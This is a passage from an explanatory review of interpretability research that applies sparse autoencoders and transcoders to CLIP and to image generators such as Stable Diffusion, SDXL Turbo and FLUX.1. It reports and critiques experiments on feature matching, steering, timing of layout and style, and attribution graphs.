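If images and text shared their directions, the distances for highly correlated pairs should be close to zero. These distances were smaller than for other pairs, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 clustered around a clearly positive value. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, for example, an image feature and a text feature that both respond to baseball have a correlation of 0.67. The distance between their directions is 0.42, so their cosine similarity is 0.58 and the angle between them is about 55 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost perpendicular, so the baseball directions are related but far from identical.

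The team also proves that any modality gap implies different directions for images and text for at least one concept. The proof adds little because it leaves out constant offsets and assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts. With offsets, a gap can exist even if every concept has a single direction. The measurements are better evidence because the SAEs in the experiments have offsets, which can account for a constant gap separately from the concept directions.

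If images and text encode the same concept in different directions, that would explain modality split. Reconstruction loss depends only on how well the SAE rebuilds each embedding, so it doesn't encourage an image and its caption to use the same feature. If the dictionary has room, the SAE achieves the lowest loss by giving the image direction and the text direction separate features. Otherwise, it has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those with small angles between them. These may represent the same concept, but they may just as well represent different ones.

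The baseball figures can illustrate what sharing costs. Take two directions φ and ψ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.58. The single direction that serves both best is their bisector, halfway between them. Its cosine similarity with each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}=\sqrt{0.79}\approx 0.89$$

Rebuilding either φ or ψ from their bisector recovers 0.89² = 79% of its squared length and loses the other 21%, which is (1 − ρ)/2. Using a separate feature for each would avoid this loss.

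The group penalty has to be strong enough to make that loss worthwhile. Continuing the illustration, with one concept that always has strength 1, these are the total losses for three possible solutions:

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Separate features | Shared bisector | Both inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.80** | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | **1.43** | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 3.20 | 2.43 | **2.00** |

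With a weak penalty, the features stay separate, and with a very strong one, the SAE's loss is lowest when it doesn't represent the concept at all. Real embeddings contain many concepts of varying strength, so these thresholds don't apply to them directly.

### Matching the features afterwards

Lee, Kwon and colleagues therefore keep the directions as they are and only renumber the features. They train the two SAEs separately, then use a standard matching algorithm to pair each image feature with one text feature in the way that maximizes total correlation. Matched features get the same number, which makes the two codes comparable.

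The first test used artificial embeddings whose true directions were known. When the image and text directions for each concept were identical, a single SAE trained on both modalities recovered them better than two separate SAEs. When the directions were close but different, the single SAE tended to merge them, and the separate SAEs did better. The case for using separate SAEs on CLIP therefore depends on its image and text directions being different.

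The next test used CLIP embeddings, with 32 active features per input and the same number of parameters for every method. A related proposal, the Iso-Energy loss, is lower when the codes for a matching image and caption have a high dot product.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | Right image first | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
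| Shared, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching the features more than doubled the best competing score for finding the right caption or image, without worsening reconstruction. The group penalty raised reconstruction error by about 17%, as expected if it merges different directions, but it did slightly better on ImageNet.

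To test steering, the team took each of the 80 object categories in MS-COCO and found the text feature whose activation differed most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. They then added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object, and searched for the images most similar to the modified embeddings. Pictures containing the object ranked higher with matched features than with any of the shared SAEs.

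The advantage of matched features is less consistent in other settings. With 64 active features, the group penalty ranked the right caption first slightly more often than matched features did (11.8% against 11.2%) and did much better on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%). On a larger OpenCLIP model, matched features ranked the right caption first barely more often than the Iso-Energy loss did (27.4% against 27.1%), and they did worse on ImageNet than an ordinary shared SAE (42.4% against 50.9%). One weakness may be that the matching is one-to-one. If a single image feature for surfboards corresponds to a cluster of caption features, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found, the algorithm can match it to only one of them and has to pair the rest with other image features.

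### What would count against different directions?

SAEs can only estimate CLIP's concept directions, which nobody can observe. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between matched features was only 0.16. If two SAEs trained on the same images can give different directions for "baseball", then a difference between an image SAE and a text SAE is weak evidence that images and text use different directions for it.

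That result is less damaging than it looks, because most of the disagreement came from features that were hardly ever active. The 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, had an average similarity of 0.92, or a distance of 0.08. That is much smaller than the 0.42 for baseball, so random variation between training runs seems unlikely to explain the whole difference for common concepts, though it might for rare ones. Lee, Kwon and colleagues don't report the natural control, which is to train two SAEs on images alone, match their features by correlation and measure the distances in the same way. If those distances were also around 0.4, the evidence for separate image and text directions would largely disappear.

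Correlation is also only a proxy for shared meaning, as they acknowledge. An image feature for baseball fields and a text feature for batters would often be active for the same pairs, because photographs of batters usually show a field, but these are different concepts and their directions could rightly differ. A correlation of 0.67 means one feature's activation accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the other's. Distances also fall as correlations rise, so part of the remaining distance may come from imperfect matches. One of the SAEs might also have split a concept into several narrower features, none of which has the direction of the whole concept.

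A comparison without SAEs would avoid some of these problems. For baseball, for example, one could subtract the average embedding of photographs without it from the average of photographs with it, do the same for captions, and measure the angle between the two resulting vectors. If the angle were close to zero for most concepts, the differences between the SAE features would probably be an artefact. A large angle would be harder to interpret, because photographs of baseball also show grass and uniforms that the captions may not mention.

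## Which concepts appear inside an image generator, and when?

CLIP summarises a finished picture in one embedding, whereas an image generator computes thousands of vectors while making a picture. One layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each, and the prompt influences this grid through cross-attention. The layer produces a new grid at every denoising step, so a 50-step run gives 12,800 vectors for that layer alone. A feature in such a layer therefore has a position in the picture and a denoising step, as well as a possible meaning.

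Most experiments below use a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages to a small grid called the bottleneck, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry some information directly from the first half to the second, bypassing the bottleneck.

### Earlier methods

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes two of the ways researchers looked inside these networks before they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One is to search the bottleneck for directions that change the picture in an interpretable way. The other is to use the cross-attention layers, which compute how strongly each position in the image draws on each word of the prompt. Displaying those strengths for the word "dog" gives a rough map of where the dog will be. These maps cover only the words of the prompt, so they can't reveal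 a concept that the model added but the prompt didn't mention.

Researchers use causal tracing to find which layers affect particular content in an image. Typically, they disrupt the prompt, restore the original activations in one layer, and check whether the missing content comes back. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, credit two studies by Basu and colleagues (2023 and 2024) with showing that different cross-attention blocks produce different elements, such as objects and style. Changing the text fed to particular layers also changed particular attributes. But each layer handles many concepts at once, and tracing doesn't separate them.

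### Decomposing SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate a picture in one to four steps. They describe their study as the first in the academic literature to interpret the internal representations of a modern text-to-image model. They switched off each of the 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt in the model's U-Net, judged the results by eye, and kept the four with the largest effects, listed here in order of processing: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

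Each block adds something to the grid it receives. The SAEs decompose only this update, separately at each position (i, j):

$$\Delta_{ij}=D^{out}_{ij}-D^{in}_{ij}\approx\sum_{\rho}s^{\rho}_{ij}\,f_\rho$$

Here D is the grid before and after the block, f_ρ is the direction of feature ρ, and s is its activation at that position. Decomposing the update rather than the whole grid shows which block a concept came from, because the grid after a block still contains everything that earlier blocks wrote.

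One-step runs on 1.5 million prompts produced 384 million training vectors per block. With a dictionary of 5,120 features and only ten active at each position, the SAEs explained between 59% (mid.0) and 74% (down.2.1) of the variance. Ten is far fewer than the several hundred features per patch that Joseph and colleagues found in CLIP, but it leaves at least a quarter of the variance unexplained. Replacing a block's update with its reconstruction changed the pictures slightly.

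To add a feature to a picture, Surkov and colleagues draw a region on the grid and add the feature's direction to the update there. They use the original update rather than the SAE's reconstruction of it, which would introduce error. This let them put tiger stripes on a pirate's face while leaving the rest of the picture largely intact.

### What the blocks do

The team examined the most active features on a prompt for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. The features differed from block to block, roughly in line with the effects of removing each block entirely.

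| Block | Effect of removing the block | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Sizes, orientations and framing change | Cartoon-like sloth face, party lights, type of suit |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | Lower right of faces, people in the background |
| up.0.0 | Local details change | Buttons on a suit, lower jaw of an animal, tops of tents |
| up.0.1 | Most colours and textures disappear | Animal hair, shadows, glowing lights |

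Surkov and colleagues call down.2.1 the composition block, up.0.0 the detail block and up.0.1 the style block. Users of the model already knew informally about the composition and style roles. The role of mid.0 remains unclear, partly because changing its features has so little visible effect.

Two tests checked the role of up.0.1, the style block. The regions that activate one of its features should be similar in colour, and their colours did vary less than those of regions that activate features in other blocks. Changing an up.0.1 feature also altered pixels in its active region about three to five times as much as pixels elsewhere. For down.2.1 the ratio was only about 1.3, as expected of a block that arranges the whole scene.

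The detail block depends more on context. When the team activated a single feature in up.0.0 with an empty prompt, the model produced abstract pictures that nobody could relate to the feature's usual examples. With an ordinary prompt, many of the same features had the expected effect, so they may work only when other blocks have already supplied an object to add the detail to.

### Labelling and testing the features

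GPT-4o wrote the labels for features in down.2.1. For each feature, it received pictures that did not activate the feature, pictures that activated it with increasing strength, and the strongest examples, along with copies that hid the inactive regions. Its labels range from the concrete "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" to the vague "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". Its labels for the other three blocks were not good enough to use.

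Surkov and colleagues first tested whether pictures that activate the same feature resemble one another. They sampled strongly activating pictures for each feature and compared their CLIP embeddings. The average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.76 in the four blocks, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. Pictures generated from the same prompt scored 0.89. SAE features are thus more specific than neurons, but in mid.0 the difference is only 0.03.

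Two further tests used the labels for down.2.1. For each feature, the team first ran the 100 prompts closest in wording to its label. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of the resulting pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts, so a label such as "glasses" predicts the feature fairly well but often misses. The second test activated one feature on an empty prompt and measured how well the picture matched the label. The average similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for the feature's own strongest examples and well above the 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o had not seen the pictures from the empty prompt, so this is good evidence that the features cause roughly what their labels describe.

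To compare features with other ways of editing, the team built a benchmark called RIEBench. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example a cute little pig and a cute little bunny. An edit proceeds as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise.
2. Outline the pig and the bunny with a segmentation program.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are inside one outline than inside the other.
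4. Generate the bunny again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.

A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while keeping it visually close to the original bunny picture. The features did better than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. They also did better than simple steering, which adds the block's whole update for the pig and subtracts its update for the bunny. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

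The simple method was nonetheless highly effective, and the SAE's results approached those of the simple method as more features were transferred. The features are most useful for transferring part of a difference, since the simple method can only scale all of it up or down. The benchmark is also small, with between 20 and 47 examples for each kind of edit after the team discarded pairs in which the model or the segmentation program had failed. The SAE used 160 active features per position instead of ten.

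Up.0.1 supplied most of the features that the ranking selected for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied most of those for changes to objects and poses. Down.2.1 supplied few for any edit, which surprised the researchers because the composition depends so much on that block. The benchmark's design may explain this, since both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same words. Their compositions are therefore probably similar, and the ranking does not select features that are equally active in both.

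Each of these SAEs describes one block, so showing how a feature in down.2.1 leads to features in later blocks requires a method that connects layers, such as transcoders.

### From one step to many

Surkov and colleagues applied an SAE trained on one-step pictures to SDXL Turbo's four-step setting and to the base model, Stable Diffusion XL, without further training. In both, the explained variance stayed high throughout the process, even though later steps work on a half-finished picture instead of pure noise. The set of active features also settled quickly, with a large overlap from one step to the next.

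Classifier-free guidance runs the base model both with and without the prompt, and a steering feature added to both runs mostly cancels out. Adding a tiger-stripe feature this way produced no stripes, even at double strength. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other run worked best.

This is useful for anyone who wants to steer the base model, since generating training data with a one-step model takes much less compute. However, SDXL Turbo is distilled from that base model, so the result doesn't show that features would transfer between unrelated generators. High explained variance also doesn't mean that a feature has the same effect at every step. When the team steered the base model during only part of the process, starting later preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1 began to have an effect later than those from down.2.1.

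### When layout and style become fixed

In one-step SDXL Turbo, the focus shifts from composition to detail to style across successive blocks. Earlier studies of multi-step models reported a similar order over time, with layout first, then content, and material and style last. In *Revelio* (2024), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram also used SAEs to compare layers and steps. Tinaz and colleagues tested the order over time by intervening at different stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

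They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, in three blocks around the bottleneck. To label the features without a language model, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used recognition programs to name and outline the objects in them. They named a feature "dog" if its active region and the outline of a dog had an intersection over union above 0.5, meaning that the area they shared was more than half of the total area they covered together.

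The labels can be used to predict the layout before the picture exists. At each position, the method takes the most active features, converts their labels into word embeddings, and compares these with the embedding of a word such as "church". The positions with high similarity form the predicted outline. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, outlines predicted from the bottleneck had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the final objects. Accuracy improved very little after the middle step.

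An overlap of 0.26 is modest, and a guess that every object fills the centre of the picture would also score above zero. The sampler normally adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise and the prompt already determine the final picture, which makes early prediction possible in principle. It is still surprising that the layout can be recovered from the network's activations so early, when its output shows no trace of it.

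To test when the layout can still be changed, and not just predicted, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them everywhere else. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a car and a banana, and all four quarters. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole grid in 1,000 pictures. They counted a style edit as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount. They made both kinds of edit in the bottleneck.

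| Result | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture closer to the chosen style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Visual change caused by the style edit | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Chance in the first row is 25%, so late edits had no effect on layout and middle edits had little. In one middle-stage attempt to move a large book, the book stayed put and a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image turned into a second book. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, while late ones changed only minor textures. The last row, which measures how different the picture looks before and after the edit, confirms that early edits changed much more than the style.

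The layout result is strong, but the edits differed in strength and duration across the three stages. The strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. Stronger edits in the middle stage might have moved more objects, although the pictures already showed distortions. The late stage covered only the last fifth of the process, half as much as each of the others, so its edits had less time to work.

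The style comparison has its own bias, which favors the middle stage. The researchers chose the three style features by inspecting examples from the middle step, then found counterparts for the other stages by comparing labels. If those counterparts were poorer matches, early and late edits would look weaker than they could be. A random change would also raise the similarity about half the time, so raising it 69% of the time is a weak result. Still, the middle stage produced three times the average gain of the others, which is hard to explain by poor matching alone.

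Skip connections let information bypass an edit in the bottleneck, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this is why moving objects required such a strong edit. They expect similar stages in other diffusion models, including those without a U-Net, but tested only this one.

### Following a feature through time

Training a separate SAE for each step makes it hard to follow a feature across steps. Feature 500 in the first step's SAE may be unrelated to feature 500 in the last step's, so researchers have to match features afterwards. Using one SAE for all steps avoids this, but its encoder has to handle activations that change a great deal as the noise disappears.

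*TIDE* adjusts the activations to the step before they reach the SAE. Huang and colleagues applied it to PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, with one SAE for each of its 28 layers. At step t, the activations x become

$$x_{mod}=x\cdot(1+\mathrm{scale}_t)+\mathrm{shift}_t$$

so that a large value in a noisy early step and a smaller one in a clean late step can activate the same feature. The scale and shift start from the values that PixArt-α itself uses to adjust its layers to each step.

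The improvement is small. On pictures outside the training data, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction rose from 0.962 to 0.964. A simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of the patches in each picture, had raised the similarity much more, from 0.935 to 0.962. The error on new pictures is ten times the 0.001 reported in the abstract, which describes the performance as state of the art. If the stated sparsity of 5% is the share of features that are active, nearly 3,700 of the 73,728 features are active for each patch.

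Huang and colleagues collected about 1,000 pictures of each concept they chose and looked for the features behind it. They found features for "near", "far", "shadow", an eagle and an eagle's beak. They conclude that the model learns concepts at several levels, from depth to parts of objects. The examples fit that conclusion, but because the researchers selected the concepts, they don't show how much of the dictionary has a clear meaning. The activations changed most abruptly at the step where contours appeared, which agrees with the order Tinaz and colleagues found.

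Yeung and colleagues approached the problem differently and trained an SAE on what changes between steps. They sampled six of the 50 steps in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before. The residual is the part that the prediction misses:

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

where aᵢ is the activation at sampled step i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the fitted matrix and offset. One SAE then learns from the first activation and the five residuals together, so each feature covers the whole process.

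Suppose "necklace" first appears at the third of six sampled steps with strength 1, then loses a tenth of its strength at each later step. Its strengths are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Multiplying the previous strength by 0.9 predicts every value after the third step, which leaves residuals of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An SAE trained on these residuals has to reconstruct the necklace only at the third step, while an ordinary SAE has to do so at four steps. The real linear predictions explained about 67% of the variance at later steps, so much of the activation carries over from one step to the next.

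With the subtraction, 64% of features had at least three-fifths of their change concentrated in one transition between sampled steps, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the same sequences without it. The subtraction also makes the SAE worse at reconstructing the raw activations.

Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features record when something happened during generation. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as a cat and a tiger, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points. They then trained a classifier to identify the point from the difference in feature activations, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

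| SAE design | All features | Five features | Follows a feature over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals, whole sequence | 45% | 40% | Yes |
| Raw activations, whole sequence | 31% | 33% | Yes |
| Residuals, one SAE per step | 63% | 42% | No |
| Raw activations, one shared SAE | 35% | 32% | Yes |

When the classifier could use every feature, separate SAEs for each step located the change best, because each of their features belongs to one step and so indicates the timing. With only five features, this advantage almost disappeared. The residual method is the best of the designs that can follow a feature across steps, but it is right only 45% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that an earlier switch changes the picture more, so the size of the change is confounded with its timing. When the researchers removed the overall size of the change, accuracy rose to 54%.

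They also compared their method with a *TIDE*-style SAE of their own on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures of a given class. Using five features, the residual SAE identified the point at which the class changed in 62% of cases and the *TIDE*-style SAE did so in 54%, where chance was 33%. After they removed the size of the change, the two performed equally well. Neither test shows what the features mean, and Yeung and colleagues found that five features didn't identify the kind of edit.

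### Diffusion transformers

FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. It has no bottleneck and processes words and image patches in the same attention layers, so the older methods for U-Nets can't be applied to it directly. *ConceptAttention* (2025) adapts attention maps to such models. A user supplies words such as "dragon" and "sky", which pass through the attention layers without affecting the picture, and the method compares the layers' output for each word with their output for each patch. This produces a map for each word without training a dictionary. The words need not be in the prompt, but the method only maps concepts that the user names.

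Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that can generate an image in one step. At first, more than 99% of the features died, even with the usual countermeasure. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance with fewer than 1,000 live features, because most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions and an SAE can score well by reconstructing only those.

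Rescaling the activations before training so that every direction varied equally solved the problem, reducing the share of dead features to below 30%. The same problem could arise in work on other large generators, and explained variance alone would not have revealed it here.

They compared the SAEs with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary from actual activations:

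1. Try to reconstruct a new activation from the entries already in the dictionary.
2. If the error is above a threshold, add the activation itself as a new entry.
3. Continue through the training data.

ITDA decomposes an activation by searching for a good sparse combination of dictionary entries instead of using a trained encoder. Building the dictionary can take minutes, and every entry comes from a known image patch. ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

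To test interpretability, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each feature from the pictures that activated it most. It then judged whether individual pictures, with the active region highlighted, fitted the description. SAEs and ITDA scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored extremely high. Using only the strongest examples favours descriptions that are too broad, as with Gao and colleagues' "stop" feature.

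Although ITDA and the SAE scored equally, an inspection of their features showed that ITDA entries mostly represented general properties such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The SAE would therefore work better for removing hats from a picture. Each ITDA entry is an actual activation and contains everything in its patch, which may be why the entries seldom isolate an object.

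Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps produced visible artefacts, so Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five. Subtracting a feature needed much more elaborate prompts and sometimes removed small details. They suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have prepared a related picture. Surkov and colleagues saw something similar in the detail block of SDXL Turbo.

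Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on one layer of FLUX.1 Schnell and used its features in four-step runs and in FLUX.1 Dev, which takes 25 steps in their examples. To get good pictures, they added each feature at that layer and every later one, so the examples don't show the effect of that layer alone. Shabalin and colleagues trained only on activations from pure noise, so their comparison covers the start of generation. It doesn't show whether layout and style become fixed at the same stages in FLUX.1 as in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

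## Can separated concepts be used to control or audit image generators?

To use features as controls, a user has to find the right one among tens of thousands. Surkov and colleagues searched for features in SDXL Turbo either by using labels written by GPT-4o or by first generating the desired picture and comparing its activations with those of the original. The second method works well in a benchmark, but a user who already has the desired picture doesn't need to edit the original.

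### Finding a feature with a text query

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-SCOPE*, search for features using the image patches that activate them. They build an index once for each sparse autoencoder (SAE) and reuse it for every query:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and run the SAE on every patch.
2. For each feature, find the patch in each picture that activates it most, and keep the strongest 64, all from different pictures. Leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 pictures.
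3. Embed these patches with the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model, and average the embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations.
4. Embed the user's query with SigLIP 2's text encoder, and choose the feature whose average is closest to it.

The patches are necessary because a program can't directly compare a direction inside a diffusion transformer with words, the way it can with a direction in CLIP's embedding space. They also let a user see what the chosen feature responds to before applying it.

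A query such as "red dress" can easily select a feature for dresses in general. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried contrastive retrieval, which subtracts the embedding of a reference text:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ \cos\big(t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress}),\ v_i\big)$$

Here t is the text embedding and vᵢ is the average patch embedding for feature i. If the prompt already asks for a green dress, the reference is the competing description instead of the plain noun.

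To apply the feature, a segmentation program outlines the dress in the unedited picture. The generator then starts again from the same prompt and noise, and at every denoising step t the method changes the activation h at each position p:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R_t\,u$$

The mask M is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, u is the unit vector in the feature's direction, and R is the typical length of an activation at that step. A strength ρ of 0.2 therefore adds a vector about a fifth as long as a typical activation.

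### Accurate dictionaries with few usable features

A query can only retrieve a feature that exists and is active often enough to enter the index. To see what determines whether a feature meets these conditions, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two small diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. They used five layers of each model, three kinds of SAE, and five ways of preparing the activations or starting the training.

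Reconstruction was a poor guide to an SAE's quality. A TopK SAE on an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt reached an explained variance of 0.9997 while using only 1.5% of its features (about 280 of 18,432). Of 184 features the researchers sampled from it, only one was active in enough pictures to have 64 example patches. Shabalin and colleagues had the same problem with FLUX.1.

Later layers showed the opposite pattern. The last of the five layers had a lower explained variance and a higher share of used features than the first in all 30 matched pairs, although the trend across the layers in between was not always smooth. Starting the SAE's offset at the average activation instead of zero also helped at every layer. This made more features active in every comparison. For two of the three kinds of SAE, it enlarged the index by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4, and steering improved in 22 of 24 cases.

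More features didn't always improve steering, though. Once the worst dictionaries were excluded, a larger index tended to go with worse steering of Nitro-1-PixArt.

### A thousand edits with one feature each

The steering benchmark has 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The concepts cover colours, materials, patterns, local appearance (such as curly hair) and local states (such as an open umbrella). In half of the cases, the original prompt doesn't mention the target concept, and in the other half it asks for a competing one.

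Xu and colleagues compared each feature with a dense reference. To make it, they generated pictures from the original and desired prompts, averaged the activations over the target region in each, and used the difference as the steering direction. They also compared the features with generating a new picture from the desired prompt. The table gives the average gain in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. SANA-Sprint is distilled from SANA, a slower model, and the SANA tests used SANA-Sprint's SAEs.

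| Generator | Feature, direct query | Feature, contrastive query | Dense reference | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

A single feature found by contrastive retrieval achieved 79%, 69% and 82% of the dense reference's gain on the three models, averaged over 15 SAEs. The best SAEs reached 86%, 78% and 86%. These are good results for a method that isn't given the desired picture. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, while states such as an open umbrella were harder.

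Changing the prompt worked about as well as steering on the target, or better, so the case for steering depends on how well it preserves the rest of the picture. On SANA-Sprint, steering with a single feature from one typical SAE changed the area outside the target by 0.157 on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change. Steering with the dense reference direction changed it by 0.147, and using a new prompt changed it by 0.393. Both kinds of steering therefore preserve the surroundings much better than a new prompt does, but the single feature has no advantage over the dense direction.

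The gains are also biased upward, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for every case and kept the one with the highest gain. A user would have to do the same or accept a weaker edit. The researchers used SigLIP 2 to choose the features, select the strengths and score the results, so a feature that exploits a quirk of SigLIP 2 would look successful at every stage. They gave the dense reference the same choice of strengths, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not use SigLIP 2 to choose its direction. The benchmark doesn't include randomly chosen features, which would show how much gain comes from keeping the best of ten attempts. People who judged the pictures without knowing which method produced them could settle whether the dresses had turned red.

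### Tracing a feature to its causes

A retrieved feature may be the last stage of a longer computation. If a "stop sign" feature activates a "red" feature inside the generator, suppressing "red" leaves its cause in place, and the remaining layers may restore the colour. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for such causes in FLUX.1 Schnell. They describe their work as the first to apply transcoders to this type of diffusion transformer.

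In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1, words and image patches have separate MLPs and interact only in the attention layers. Mazur and colleagues call the word vectors the text stream and the patch vectors the image stream. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. An SAE describes the vector at one point, so a link between features on either side of an MLP has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear computation. A transcoder replaces that computation with features that read from the MLP's input and write to its output. In tests on three blocks, the transcoders were about as accurate as, or slightly more accurate than, SAEs with the same number of active features.

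To explain why a target feature is active, the method runs the generator once on a prompt and records what the attention layers did. It then holds the attention weights and a few scaling factors fixed, which turns the rest of the calculation into a sum. The target's input h, before the ReLU, is a constant b plus contributions A from earlier features, from the transcoders' errors and from the model's original inputs:

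$$h-b=\sum_{\text{features}}A+\sum_{\text{errors}}A+\sum_{\text{inputs}}A$$

The contribution of an earlier feature i is

$$A_i=z_i\,(g\odot s)^{\top}f_i$$

where zᵢ is its activation, fᵢ is the direction it writes, s is the block's scaling of its MLP output, and g measures how much h responds to a small change in the stream after that block.

Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is a feature for red. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a "stop sign" feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, while a "white" feature with activation 2 and a weight of −0.4 contributes −0.8. If nothing else contributes, the total is 0.7, and the red feature is active even though the prompt asks for white.

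Each contributing feature has its own causes, so the program repeats the calculation for the most influential ones, up to 1,000 times. This takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. The program then merges the copies of a feature at different positions and removes weak links. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features with a signed number on each link. For a target in the image stream, the graph typically has about 310 nodes.

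### How much the graphs explain

The graphs explain text features much better than image features. These are the average shares of h − b in the finished graphs:

| Source | Text-stream targets | Image-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Errors | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Original inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The errors include what the transcoders failed to reproduce and the contributions of features beyond the program's tracing limit. For image features, less than half of the total therefore comes from features that a person could inspect. The graphs also can't show why an attention layer attends to a particular word, because they treat the attention weights as given. They don't cover the later blocks, which include 38 that process words and patches together.

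Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by removing single features from the original model and measuring the effect on other features. The predicted and actual effects had a median rank correlation of 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. The graphs therefore contain information about causes, but they often rank the smaller effects incorrectly.

### From prompt to picture

For 20 target features in the image stream, the team built a graph at each of the four denoising steps. The text stream accounted for 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The early steps therefore depend mainly on the prompt, and the late ones on the partly formed image, which the prompt has already shaped.

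An intervention confirmed this shift. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Tinaz and colleagues found a similar limit on late changes to the layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The shift away from the text stream was nearly the same in FLUX.1 Dev, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the text stream still supplied 36.1% of the attribution at the last noise level tested.

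The graphs also contain negative links, which a search for active features would miss. One text feature that is active for "dog" appeared to inhibit cat features. Reversing it had no visible effect on pictures of dogs, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 2.8% of pictures. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 36.1%. Because the strengths also changed, this isn't a clean test of the extra feature, but it suggests that replacing one concept with another can take more than removing the original.

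In another case, the graph helped the team choose between suppressing two features that both respond to reflections. The earlier feature was the later one's main source in the graph. Among pictures whose reflection weakened or disappeared, the water or mirror stayed intact in 86.4% when the team suppressed the earlier feature, compared with 37.5% when they suppressed the later one. Suppressing two other features from the earlier layer, which had little influence in the graph, changed nothing.

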